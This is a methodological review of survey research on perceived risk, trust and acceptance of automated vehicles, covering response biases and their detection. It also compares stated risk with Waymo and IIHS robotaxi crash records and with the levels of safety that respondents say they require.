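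The coefficients can't be ranked by size across the rows of the table. The 0.69 for Level 2 drivers is for the path from safety to trust, while the −0.78 for Hungarians is for the path from trust to risk. The outcomes also vary, from a stated intention to a choice between two taxis. Even within one study, adding a predictor can cut a coefficient by two thirds, as it did for trust among Level 2 drivers. Comparisons between risks are safest when the same people rated all the risks and the same model included them.

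### From intention to actual use

In most of these studies, the final outcome is what people say they would do. In Tehran, 53% of respondents had never heard of shared automated vehicles before the survey, so they formed an intention after watching a short introductory video. In Hungary, respondents averaged 4.31 out of 7 on whether they would use a self-driving car if the opportunity arose, but 3.71 on whether they would buy one as their next car. Level 5 cars were not on sale at the time, so neither answer committed respondents to using or buying one.

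The taxi choices in Newcastle and Toronto are more realistic because people had to weigh safety against fares and waiting times, although they didn't have to pay or get in. Nordhoff and colleagues came closest to measuring use, but they relied on drivers' own reports. All of those drivers had a car with the technology, so the sample probably leaves out many people who found it too frightening to buy.

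According to the 17-country study, whether people act on their intentions may also depend on price, insurance, regulation and the availability of suitable vehicles. Perceived risk may also change after a few rides. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* describes a study of 300 students who had ridden in an automated vehicle. Their views on safety affected acceptance directly, unlike in the surveys where the effect was almost entirely through trust.

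Robotaxi services make a better test possible. According to Liu and colleagues, the Chinese company Baidu had 400 automated taxis in Wuhan in 2024. Researchers could ask residents of such a city to rate their perceived risk, trust and intention to ride, and then, with permission, check their taxi bookings for the next six months. The useful comparison would be between taxi riders who chose a driverless car and those who paid for one with a driver on the same kind of trip.

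## Biases in people's answers and how to detect them

Some of the correlation between perceived risk and trust in surveys comes from how researchers design the surveys. They may ask about the same thing twice under different names, or ask people who have no experience with automated vehicles. Some of these problems exaggerate the relationship between risk and trust, and others hide it.

### Items that belong to both scales

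Avetisyan and colleagues measured trust with the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, designed it to measure trust in a car in one particular situation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) gives the wording of its six items, which in paraphrase are:

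- I trusted the automation
- I would have driven better myself
- the car drove well enough for me to do something else
- the situation was risky
- the car's judgement was safe
- the car reacted appropriately to its surroundings

Agreeing that the situation was risky lowers a person's trust score. If they also rate the risk on a separate scale, the same judgement counts towards both scores.

Suppose a trust score is the sum of six unrelated items, each with a variance of 1. Five have nothing to do with perceived risk, and the sixth is the risk rating itself, reversed. The covariance between the trust score and the risk rating is then −1, and the variance of the trust score is 6, so

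correlation = −1 / √6 ≈ −0.41

A researcher would conclude that people who see more risk trust the car less, although the other five items are unrelated to risk. The effect is smaller if those five items correlate with each other, as the items of a good scale should. At a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance of the trust score rises to 16 and the score's correlation with perceived risk shrinks to −0.25. It shrinks further if the two risk questions differ, as they did in 2025. But the item about safe judgement resembles the safety part of the four-part rating, which adds to the overlap.

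Trust fell by about 1.85 points after the drive with errors, and the trust scale's risk item can't explain that drop. If that item worsened by 1.4 points, as the four-part rating did, the other five must have worsened by about 1.9 points on average, so leaving it out would barely change the drop. The item matters much more when researchers correlate risk and trust ratings across people.

The overlap is larger in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*. Its ten-item trust score includes an item about feeling safe as well as the two reverse-scored danger items. If these three items repeated a risk rating, and the other seven were unrelated to it and to each other, trust and risk would correlate at −0.75. The score also covers whether using the vehicle would be a good idea and whether the respondent would recommend it to friends, both of which are close to acceptance.

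The simplest remedy is to recalculate the trust score without the overlapping items and see how much the correlation changes. However, the shortened scale is no longer the one earlier researchers tested. Some would also object that feeling safe when vulnerable is part of trust, so the shortened scale measures a narrower kind of trust.

Another option is to keep the questions separate from the start. In *What Did My Car Say?*, participants rated how comfortable they would feel relying on the car in one question and the risk of harm in the situation in another. The two questions share little wording, but a bad impression of the car could still affect both answers.

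### Answering habits and general liking

Common method bias is correlation that arises because the same person gave both ratings, at the same time and in the same way. It can push the correlation in either direction. Suppose people's real perceived risk and real trust correlate at −0.4. Each rating has a loading of 0.8 on what it is supposed to measure, and may also reflect a habit of answering that is unrelated to either:

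correlation between ratings = 0.8 × 0.8 × (−0.4) + habit's loading on risk × habit's loading on trust

| Habit | Loading on risk | Loading on trust | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.256 |
| Agreeing with most statements | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.096 |
| Liking automated vehicles in general | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.416 |

When people have no habitual way of answering, random error alone weakens the correlation between perceived risk and trust to −0.256. A tendency to agree hides most of the remaining correlation, because people with this tendency agree both that the car is risky and that they trust it. General liking of the car instead strengthens the correlation to −0.416, which is close to the true value only because the effects of liking and random error nearly cancel out. General liking also makes the items within each scale more consistent, so a researcher who applied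 the usual correction for random error would get −0.52.

Researchers can cancel out a tendency to agree by balancing favourable and unfavourable statements in each scale. Balancing does not remove the bias from general liking, and the unfavourable items may form a separate group for reasons that are hard to identify. In *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, de Winter and Nordhoff (2022) analysed a 17-country survey about Level 3 cars and left out four items about concerns, including general safety and accidents caused by malfunctions. These items correlated only weakly with the others. The researchers suspected that the negative wording caused this, though people may also worry about accidents regardless of how much they like the cars.

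Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, faced the same ambiguity. They showed 1,485 Americans a video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, one performing well and the other badly. Participants filled in a common trust scale with seven favourable and five unfavourable items. Two factors fitted the answers better than one, so the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are different things. As further evidence, they reported that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust.

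A habit of giving high numbers could produce the same pattern. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, their correlations with positive feelings might be 0.29 and −0.29. If the habit added 0.12 to both, they would become 0.41 and −0.17. It could also explain why negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. Researchers who find that perceived risk and perceived safety form separate factors should also consider this possibility.

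The study also shows how a general impression can affect a risk rating. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the risk of a car that drove safely through a city at 39 on average. They rated a chatbot that got simple facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky, at 46. Some participants may have been thinking about the harm that false information can do. But others probably rated the chatbot as risky because it performed badly, and people who watch a car drive incompetently may rate it as risky for the same reason.

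### Harman's test, marker variables and separate measurement

Researchers often check for common method bias with Harman's single-factor test. They analyse all the items together and conclude that bias isn't a serious problem if one factor explains less than half of the variation. The test is easy to run but gives misleading results. Take four risk items and four trust items with the loadings in the table above:

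| What affects the answers | Variation explained by the largest component | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 49% | Passes |
| A tendency to agree | 47% | Passes |
| General liking | 63% | Fails |
| No bias, but risk and trust really correlate at −0.9 | 65% | Fails |

The test does not detect the tendency to agree, which hid more than half of the correlation between the ratings, and it wrongly indicates bias when risk and trust are closely related. The 17-country survey would fail the test because its largest component explained 55% of the variation. de Winter and Nordhoff found that this figure was 49% among people who took more than 20 minutes, so that group would just pass, but passing is weak evidence that their answers were free of bias.

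A marker variable is a question that should have nothing to do with the subject, such as whether the respondent likes the colour blue. If its answers correlate with the ratings anyway, an answering habit is the likely reason. Researchers can then use that correlation to correct the one between risk and trust:

corrected correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) / (1 − marker correlation)

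Someone who tends to agree with statements will also agree that she likes blue. If this habit affects the marker as strongly as it affects the ratings, the marker correlates with each rating at 0.16, and the correction changes the correlation between the ratings from −0.096 to −0.305. Correcting for random error as well would bring it back to −0.4. But the question about blue doesn't measure general liking for automated vehicles. If that liking is the source of the bias, the marker's correlation with the ratings is zero, and the correction leaves the inflated −0.416 unchanged. A marker that did reflect liking for the vehicles would not meet the requirement that it be unrelated to the subject.

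Asking about risk and trust on different days keeps a passing mood from affecting both sets of answers and makes it harder for people to match their earlier answers. A lasting tendency to agree, or to like new technology, would still affect the answers on both days. People who rate a particular drive a week later may also have forgotten much of it.

Splitting the sample works better for comparing drives. Half the participants rate the risk of 20 drives, the other half rate their trust in the car during the same drives, and the researcher correlates the averages for each drive. No one's answering habits can then affect both ratings. The correlation shows whether people trust the car less during drives that seem riskier, but not whether people who generally see more risk also trust the car less.

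### Correlations that follow from wording

Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Predicting Survey Responses* that many correlations in survey research follow from the meaning of the items. In their example, someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, which can be predicted without a survey. On this view, a person who says that she trusts an automated car for everyday travel almost has to say that she would use it for everyday trips. The 17-country survey includes both statements, the first as a measure of trust and the second as a measure of intention.

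Arnulf and colleagues tested the idea on four Norwegian surveys. They used computer programs to estimate how similar the items were in meaning, based on newspaper articles, business texts and a database of word meanings. They then checked how well these similarities matched the correlations in people's answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Explained by wording alone | Explained by wording and scale membership |
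|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Several theories of leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Personality | 5,332 | 0.4% | Not reported |

The paper's summary gives the variation explained by the programs as 60–86%, but the higher figures depend partly on knowing which scale each item belonged to. The programs also couldn't distinguish "it is raining" from "it is not raining". For the leadership questionnaire, the researchers therefore used theory to decide which pairs of items should correlate negatively.

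The results are still a problem for survey models of risk, trust and intention. In the survey of 255 employees, motivation seemed to mediate the effect of leadership on work outcomes, and the similarities in wording fitted the same pattern. A path from risk through trust to intention could arise in the same way if the trust items are worded like both the risk and intention items. Factor analysis didn't reveal the problem, and the models generally fitted better where wording explained more of the correlations.

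Lehtonen, Buder-Gröndahl and Nordhoff (2025), in *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses*, applied the idea to a questionnaire on accepting automated driving. They generated artificial answers from the similarity between sentences that each combined a statement with a response. These answers accounted for 40% of the correlations in the human data. That share is substantial, though smaller than the share wording explained in the leadership surveys.

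Similar wording may reflect real connections between beliefs. People who think a car is dangerous tend to distrust it, and they write about danger and distrust together, so a program trained on text will score the two ideas as similar. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) concludes that language models capture part of the deeper structure of people's beliefs. If so, a correlation that can be predicted from text doesn't necessarily come from wording alone, though we may have learned little new from the survey.

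In a follow-up study, *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) hid some of the answers that 500 people had given about automated cars. They then filled in the missing answers using language models and simpler programs that relied on similar wording. The language models were more accurate whether they were given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers, which suggests that the answers contain more than repeated wording. However, these data are public, so the models may have been trained on them. On an unpublished survey about light electric vehicles, the language models had no clear advantage when given only 20% of the answers.

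Arnulf and colleagues acknowledge that the wording account can't predict how a person will answer the first item. Wording may explain why people who rate a drive as risky also say they distrust the car, but it can't explain why the same items get worse ratings after a drive with errors. Wording is therefore much less of a problem for experiments that compare average ratings than for survey models.

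Researchers can check their items for similar wording before collecting data. Hommel and Arslan trained a model for this purpose in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*. In their pilot study, its accuracy was 0.71 for correlations between items and 0.89 for correlations between scales. If such a model predicts a strong correlation between a risk item and a trust item, one of them is worth rewriting. Subtracting the predicted correlation from the observed one would be a mistake, because it would also remove any real relationship that is reflected in language.

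Similar wording could also make countries look more alike than they are. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* reports that similarities between questions, calculated in English, predicted Norwegians' answers, and asks whether such surveys can detect cultural differences at all. When a questionnaire gives the same pattern in 17 countries, its wording may be part of the reason.

### Answers from people who have never ridden in one

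Most survey respondents have to imagine the vehicle. de Winter and Nordhoff suggest that this partly explains why their measures were so hard to separate. The scores for six groups of items, such as perceived safety and trust, ease of use, and intention, correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.82. In a review of hundreds of studies of other technologies, similar measures correlated at 0.28 to 0.60. Someone who has never used a Level 3 car may have one vague opinion of it and answer every question with that opinion.

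One check is to ask the same people before and after their first ride. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues had 30 people drive a Mercedes with Level 3 automation on a German motorway. The participants watched a two-minute video about the system before giving their first ratings.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.84 | 6.12 |
| Mistrust | 2.55 | 2.03 |
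| Perceived safety | 4.43 | 4.70 |
| Anxiety | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| Intention to use | 5.60 | 6.03 |

Trust rose by 1.28 points, but perceived safety rose by only 0.27, which could be due to chance (the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.61). Imagined answers about safety may therefore have been roughly right on average, while those about trust were much too low. Anxiety had little room to fall because it was already close to the bottom of the scale.

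These changes may not apply to other drives, because the system worked only in traffic at up to 60 km/h and stayed on for an average of 3.2 minutes at a time. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without driving, so some of the change may come from thinking about the questions again. A longer trip could produce different results, especially if something goes wrong. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that trust fell after malfunctions and requests to take over, then recovered while the system worked without errors. Telling people about the system's limits beforehand prevented this temporary fall.

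Comparing people with and without experience is easier but less informative. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), people who had never used automotive AI expected it to be harder to learn and less helpful, and were less willing to use it. Using the technology may have improved people's opinions, but those who liked the idea were also more likely to have tried it.

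Interviews with regular users can reveal what other respondents fail to imagine. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a Level 2 system. Some felt safe even when the car braked suddenly or too late, because they could take over at once. Someone who has never supervised such a car might judge the late braking without considering that they could correct it. But these drivers had joined a test programme and responded to a request on social media, so they were probably keener on the technology than most people.

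### Framing and question order

The way researchers introduce a vehicle can suggest how risky it is. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* began its survey by saying that the vehicles "bring a passenger from one location to another safely", then asked participants to rate whether the vehicles would be dangerous. Everyone read the same description, so it can't explain why some people trusted the vehicles more than others, but it may have raised average trust.

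Framing seems to affect answers most when people have little other information. In the 2025 video experiment, for example, the briefing had a clear effect only before people watched the drives. Surveys of people who have never seen an automated vehicle in action are more like the measurement taken before the drives. Researchers can test how much a survey's wording matters by giving random halves of the sample different descriptions. This shows the difference between the two versions, though neither is necessarily neutral.

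Earlier questions can also frame later ones. A passenger who has just rated the chance of an accident may be thinking of crashes when she rates her trust. Avetisyan and colleagues do not report varying the order of the trust, risk and emotion questions. Scharowski and colleagues always put their main trust scale first and randomized the order of the other scales, which kept those scales from influencing the trust scores, at least after the first video.

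Randomising the order of the scales lets researchers check for an order effect by comparing people who rated risk first with those who rated trust first. It spreads the effect evenly over the sample but doesn't remove it, and small studies will often fail to detect it. If 70 people were split evenly between the two orders and their trust ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, a standard significance test would miss an order effect of 0.3 points about seven times in ten.

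### Wanting to give a good impression

People may understate their fear because they don't want to seem timid, or praise a car because its developers are watching. In the Mercedes study, a supervisor filmed the participants and took notes on their reactions. All 30 said in the interview afterwards that they had felt safe, though ten needed a little time to get used to the car. But the average rating for perceived safety on the questionnaire was only 4.70 out of 7. Politeness could explain the gap, but the questionnaire may also have made people think about more than that one short drive.

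Passengers may answer more frankly if they can do so in private. Schneider and colleagues developed a phone app in which passengers report their feelings during a ride by choosing emojis. They designed it to record when feelings occur, but it also lets passengers report being nervous without saying so aloud. German law still requires a safety operator on board, whose presence may make passengers feel safer and answer more politely.

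A researcher could measure how a listener's presence affects answers by having a random half of the passengers answer aloud and the others on a phone. If those who answer aloud report less risk, the listener's presence is probably the reason. The comparison wouldn't detect people who also give flattering answers on the phone.

### Careless answers

Some people rush through questionnaires and tick almost anything. Their answers can create correlations as well as weaken them. Suppose that among careful respondents, risk averages 2 out of 7 and trust averages 6, each with a standard deviation of one point and no correlation between them. If one respondent in ten ticks 4 every time, risk and trust will correlate at −0.29 in the whole sample. The careless respondents give higher risk ratings and lower trust ratings, on average, than the careful ones, so they look like worried people.

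In the 17-country survey, the largest component explained 60% of the variation among people who finished in under 10 minutes, compared with 49% among those who took more than 20. De Winter and Nordhoff conclude that response style is part of the reason one component dominates. It probably isn't the whole reason, since that component remained strong among the slowest respondents. People with a simple, uniform opinion may also finish sooner because they have less to think about.

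To find careless respondents, researchers can include items that tell people which answer to choose, and look for repeated answer patterns and implausibly short completion times. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* used all three methods. Scharowski and colleagues used two such items and also asked participants about the quality of their own answers, which led them to remove six of 1,500 participants. A person can pass these checks and still pay little attention to the other items. Strict rules may also remove people who read quickly or who sincerely give every item the same rating. It is therefore worth reporting the results with and without the excluded respondents.

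### Who takes part

Researchers often study the people who are easiest to reach. The young adults in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* averaged 20.7 years old, 74% were women, and most had ties to the same university. The Mercedes drivers came from a participant pool at a technical university and had a strong interest in technology. Samples like these can still show that errors lower trust, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much risk the public perceives.

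Schneider and colleagues tried to make this problem visible. Before the ride, participants rated 17 statements about automated driving, new technology and trust in machines from 1 to 5. The researchers used the average to sort them into four groups:

| Average | Group |
|---|---|
| 4.5 or above | Enthusiasts |
| 3.25 to 4.5 | Pragmatists |
| 2.75 to 3.25 | Conservatives |
| Below 2.75 | Rejecters |

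If a sample has too few rejecters, researchers can give the rejecters' answers more weight. Suppose 5 of 100 passengers are rejecters with an average risk rating of 5.5, and the rest average 3.5. The sample mean is then 3.6. If rejecters make up a quarter of the public, the weighted mean is 4.0, but five people's answers then have a quarter of the total weight. Those five also agreed to get into the car, so they may be less afraid of it than the rejecters who stayed at home.

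## Comparing perceived risk with crash records and acceptable risk

After the drive with errors, in which the car never hit anyone, the control group in the 2025 video experiment gave an average risk rating of 5.40 out of 7. The scale doesn't define how many crashes a 5 stands for, and one passenger's 5 may be another's 3. Researchers can therefore use the ratings to compare how risky two drives seemed, but not to determine whether passengers overestimated the risk of either one.

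Actual risk also varies with the vehicle, the road and the type of crash, so no single figure can be compared with the rating. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless taxis with human drivers in four American cities. The taxis' crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Someone who thinks driverless taxis are slightly safer than human drivers is therefore roughly right about San Francisco but much too pessimistic about Phoenix.

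### Questions with a checkable answer

To compare people's beliefs with crash records, researchers have to ask for an answer in the same units. They could ask for the number of crashes per million miles, but few people have any sense of that figure even for ordinary cars. It may help to supply the human figure and a distance that people can picture:

"Suppose 1,000 people in your city each drive 10,000 miles. Together, their cars are in about 41 crashes reported to the police. If driverless taxis drove the same distance on the same streets, how many such crashes would they be in?"

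The 41 comes from Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 4.06 per million miles. Their rate for the taxis was 1.28, so the correct answer is about 13. A respondent who says 41 thinks the taxis are as safe as human drivers, and one who says 80 thinks they are about twice as dangerous. But someone with no idea may pick a number close to 41. Researchers can avoid this by asking respondents to estimate both numbers and dividing one by the other, though some of the answers will then be wild guesses.

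The question should also specify whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives national figures for 2022 that work out to 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Two people who agree about the danger could give answers that differ by a factor of 1.8 if one counts crashes and the other counts vehicles.

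An easier question is whether the car is safer or more dangerous than an average human driver on the same trip. Most people can answer that, but their answers give only the direction of the difference unless they also estimate its size.

### Crash records for robotaxis

Almost all the good comparisons are about Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Other companies do not publish their mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body where Teoh works. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often those companies' vehicles crash.

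Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the company reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

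Without that step, the count would have been 372, or 7.4 per million miles, and robotaxis would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers instead of about a third as dangerous. The high-risk group in the 2025 video experiment read a similar comparison, 9.1 accidents against 4.1.

Waymo makes its own comparison from the same federal reports, and by June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles in five cities. The comparison counts every crash with a reported injury and raises the figure for human drivers to allow for unreported injury crashes. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that paper found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the paper found an 85% reduction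 in suspected serious injuries.

Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the insurer Swiss Re's study, carried out with Waymo, of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent car models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

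| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Those with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
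| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two injury comparisons show similar reductions but use different rates. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate by only about half. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. If a respondent estimated the human rate at 3, the answer would be far too low by Waymo's benchmark and far too high by Teoh and colleagues'. Respondents' estimates of the ratio between the robotaxi and human crash rates are therefore easier to check than their estimates of either rate.

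About half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The empty vehicles probably don't explain most of the reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by just as much in Waymo's data.

Results for individual crash types are less certain. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo vehicles collided with cyclists slightly more often per mile than human drivers did, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. In Waymo's larger dataset, its vehicles had 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers did.

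Fatal crashes are too rare to compare the rates of automated vehicles and human drivers yet. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive roughly 680 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was below a fifth of the human rate.

These figures describe one company's vehicles on ordinary streets, without freeways or much snow, so they can't show that a risk rating of another company's robotaxi is too high. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 driverless crashes worth reporting to the police in the same federal data, but its crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of rates, which lets it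 cover every company that files federal reports. However, a crash type can make up a larger share of crashes and still happen less often per mile. In Teoh and colleagues' data, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo in 20% of Waymo crashes, compared with 11% of crashes for human drivers' cars. Per mile, this happened to Waymos about 40% less often, and its share was larger only because other crashes fell even more.

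Crash records for Level 4 taxis are even less useful for judging the risk of Level 2 cars, whose drivers may stop paying attention. Kenesei and colleagues' Hungarian respondents rated Level 5 cars, which do not exist, so their ratings cannot be compared with crash records.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

People may find an automated vehicle's risk unacceptable even if it crashes less often than human drivers do. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent concluded that people in China and South Korea want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Participants in the main survey did not give this figure themselves. The 549 in South Korea and 499 in China considered either human-driven or self-driving traffic, then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to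 "fully accept".

Fewer people accepted a risk as it became more frequent. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers for each kind of traffic and read off the frequency that a given share of people would accept:

required safety ratio = acceptable frequency for human driving / acceptable frequency for self-driving

Half of the Korean respondents accepted 10 deaths a year per million people from human driving, but only 2.2 from self-driving, a ratio of about 4.5. Averaged over different shares of the population, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, so the headline figure applies only to deaths.

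The ratio also depends on comparing self-driving with the human-driving risk that people say they would accept, which is far below the risk they live with. Compared with South Korea's actual death rate of about 85 per million, self-driving vehicles would have to be 38 times as safe to satisfy half of the Koreans. The same calculation gives 376 times as safe for half of the Chinese. But people who reject today's traffic risk in a questionnaire still travel by car, so these answers poorly predict what they would refuse to ride in. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that many people find it hard to tell one tiny frequency from another.

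For injury crashes, Waymo's vehicles are safer than the standard requires. The rates in the table imply that they are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by Waymo's count and 5.3 times as safe by Teoh and colleagues' count. However, the standard comes from Asian respondents and the crash record from American cities, and nobody yet knows whether Waymo meets the standard for deaths.

#### Equal safety, unequal acceptance

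Liu and colleagues also tested whether people are less willing to accept the same risk from a machine than from a human. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi. Half read that it had a human driver, and half read that it was a self-driving car. Both groups were told that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. On scales from 1 to 10, the self-driving car got lower ratings for acceptable risk (4.71 against 5.44) and trust (5.37 against 6.38), and much higher ratings for fear and dread (6.31 against 3.96).

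Lower trust accounted for about two thirds of the gap in risk acceptance, while fear and dread accounted for no statistically significant share. Among 273 Korean students, trust accounted for about 40% of a smaller gap, and fear again made no clear difference. For willingness to ride, however, the estimated effect of fear was three times that of trust.

One doubt about this result is whether participants believed what they read. They rated how much they trusted the taxi's driving performance, which the text had just described as average in both cases. Those who trusted the self-driving taxi less may have thought it was more dangerous than described, in which case they weren't comparing two equally safe taxis. Asking them afterwards how often they thought each taxi would crash would have shown how many believed the description.

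Another objection to using the average driver as the standard is that most drivers think they are safer than average. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88% of American participants and 77% of Swedish ones placed themselves in the safer half of their group. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average will expect a car that matches the average to double her risk.

Some of Svenson's participants must have been wrong, since only half of drivers can be in the safer half. But most drivers can be safer than the average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten have fewer crashes than that. Human crash rates also include drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, so a careful driver has good reason to want an automated vehicle that is safer than the average human driver.

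This can't be the main explanation for the students' answers, though. Both groups read about a taxi with average safety, so students with a high opinion of their own driving should have marked down the human driver as well, and 71% of the Chinese students had no driving experience.

In a final study, 120 Korean students read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk as readily as other students had accepted the human driver's (4.61 against 4.62), though the taxi still frightened them more. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their ratio of four to five times. They didn't test a taxi only two or three times as safe, so a smaller margin might have been enough.

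### What the 2026 polls asked

Polls often ask about comfort, which is not the same as perceived risk of a crash. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that 57% of people across 29 countries were uncomfortable about riding in one. Some of this unease may have little to do with crashes, since *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people fear job losses most.

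YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. These answers are compatible, because people can be uneasy about today's cars and optimistic about later ones. They may also want a machine to be several times as safe as a human driver, in which case equal safety wouldn't be enough to make them comfortable. A poll that asked only one of these questions would make Londoners look either hostile to the technology or confident in it.

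Comfort also depends on the type of vehicle. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a staff member on board.

The clearest effect of wording comes from a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 23% thought a driverless taxi would keep them safe or very safe from crime and harassment, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft. Only 9% considered driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Driverless taxis could therefore rank above Uber and Lyft or last, depending on whether a question about safety refers to crime or crashes.

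The low ranking for crashes looks mistaken, since Waymo's injury crash rate in Los Angeles is 65% below its human benchmark. The university's researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted the technology or the human drivers around it, but the crash rate reflects both risks because it includes crashes that other drivers caused.

Still, many of the residents who didn't answer "safe" may have had no firm opinion rather than thinking "dangerous", since only 5% of residents had used a driverless ride service in the previous year. Unsure respondents can lower the share answering "safe" considerably. In an American poll by YouGov (2026), 75% of adults considered driving a car safe, but only 57% said so of trains, subways and light rail. One in four was unsure about rail, and among people with an opinion, the share answering "safe" was 76% for both driving and rail.

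### Testing calibration

Perceived risk is well calibrated if people's estimates match the recorded rate for the same vehicles, streets and type of crash, within the record's margin of error. In the question about 10 million miles, Teoh and colleagues' confidence interval is about 10 to 16 crashes, so any answer in that range is as good as 13.

An average can hide large errors. If half the respondents answer 4 and half answer 41, the geometric mean, which suits ratios, is 13. The group looks perfectly calibrated, although every respondent is wrong by a factor of about three. Researchers should therefore report how many answers fall below, within and above the range.

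Estimates should also be higher for the types of crash that are more common in the record. Even a seven-point scale is useful for checking this, because ranking risks doesn't require a unit. In Waymo's data, 88 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions and 15 were collisions between vehicles at intersections. At human drivers' crash rates, the expected numbers would be 169 and 404. People with a good sense of the risks should therefore rate intersection collisions as the greater danger with a human driver, and front-to-rear collisions as the greater danger in a Waymo. Someone could get this order right and still overestimate the risk of every kind of crash.

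A study could put both kinds of question to residents of a city where Waymo operates, including people who have never used it. A random half would then read the local crash record, and everyone would answer again a few weeks later. Suppose those who read the record lower their estimate from 41 crashes to 15:

- If their risk rating also falls, the earlier rating probably reflected an overestimate of crashes.
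- If their rating stays at 5, it probably reflects something other than the number of crashes, such as dread or lack of control.

If the estimate doesn't change either, people may not believe the figures. Researchers could test this by taking a result that both Waymo and IIHS have published, then telling some participants that it comes from Waymo and others that it comes from IIHS.

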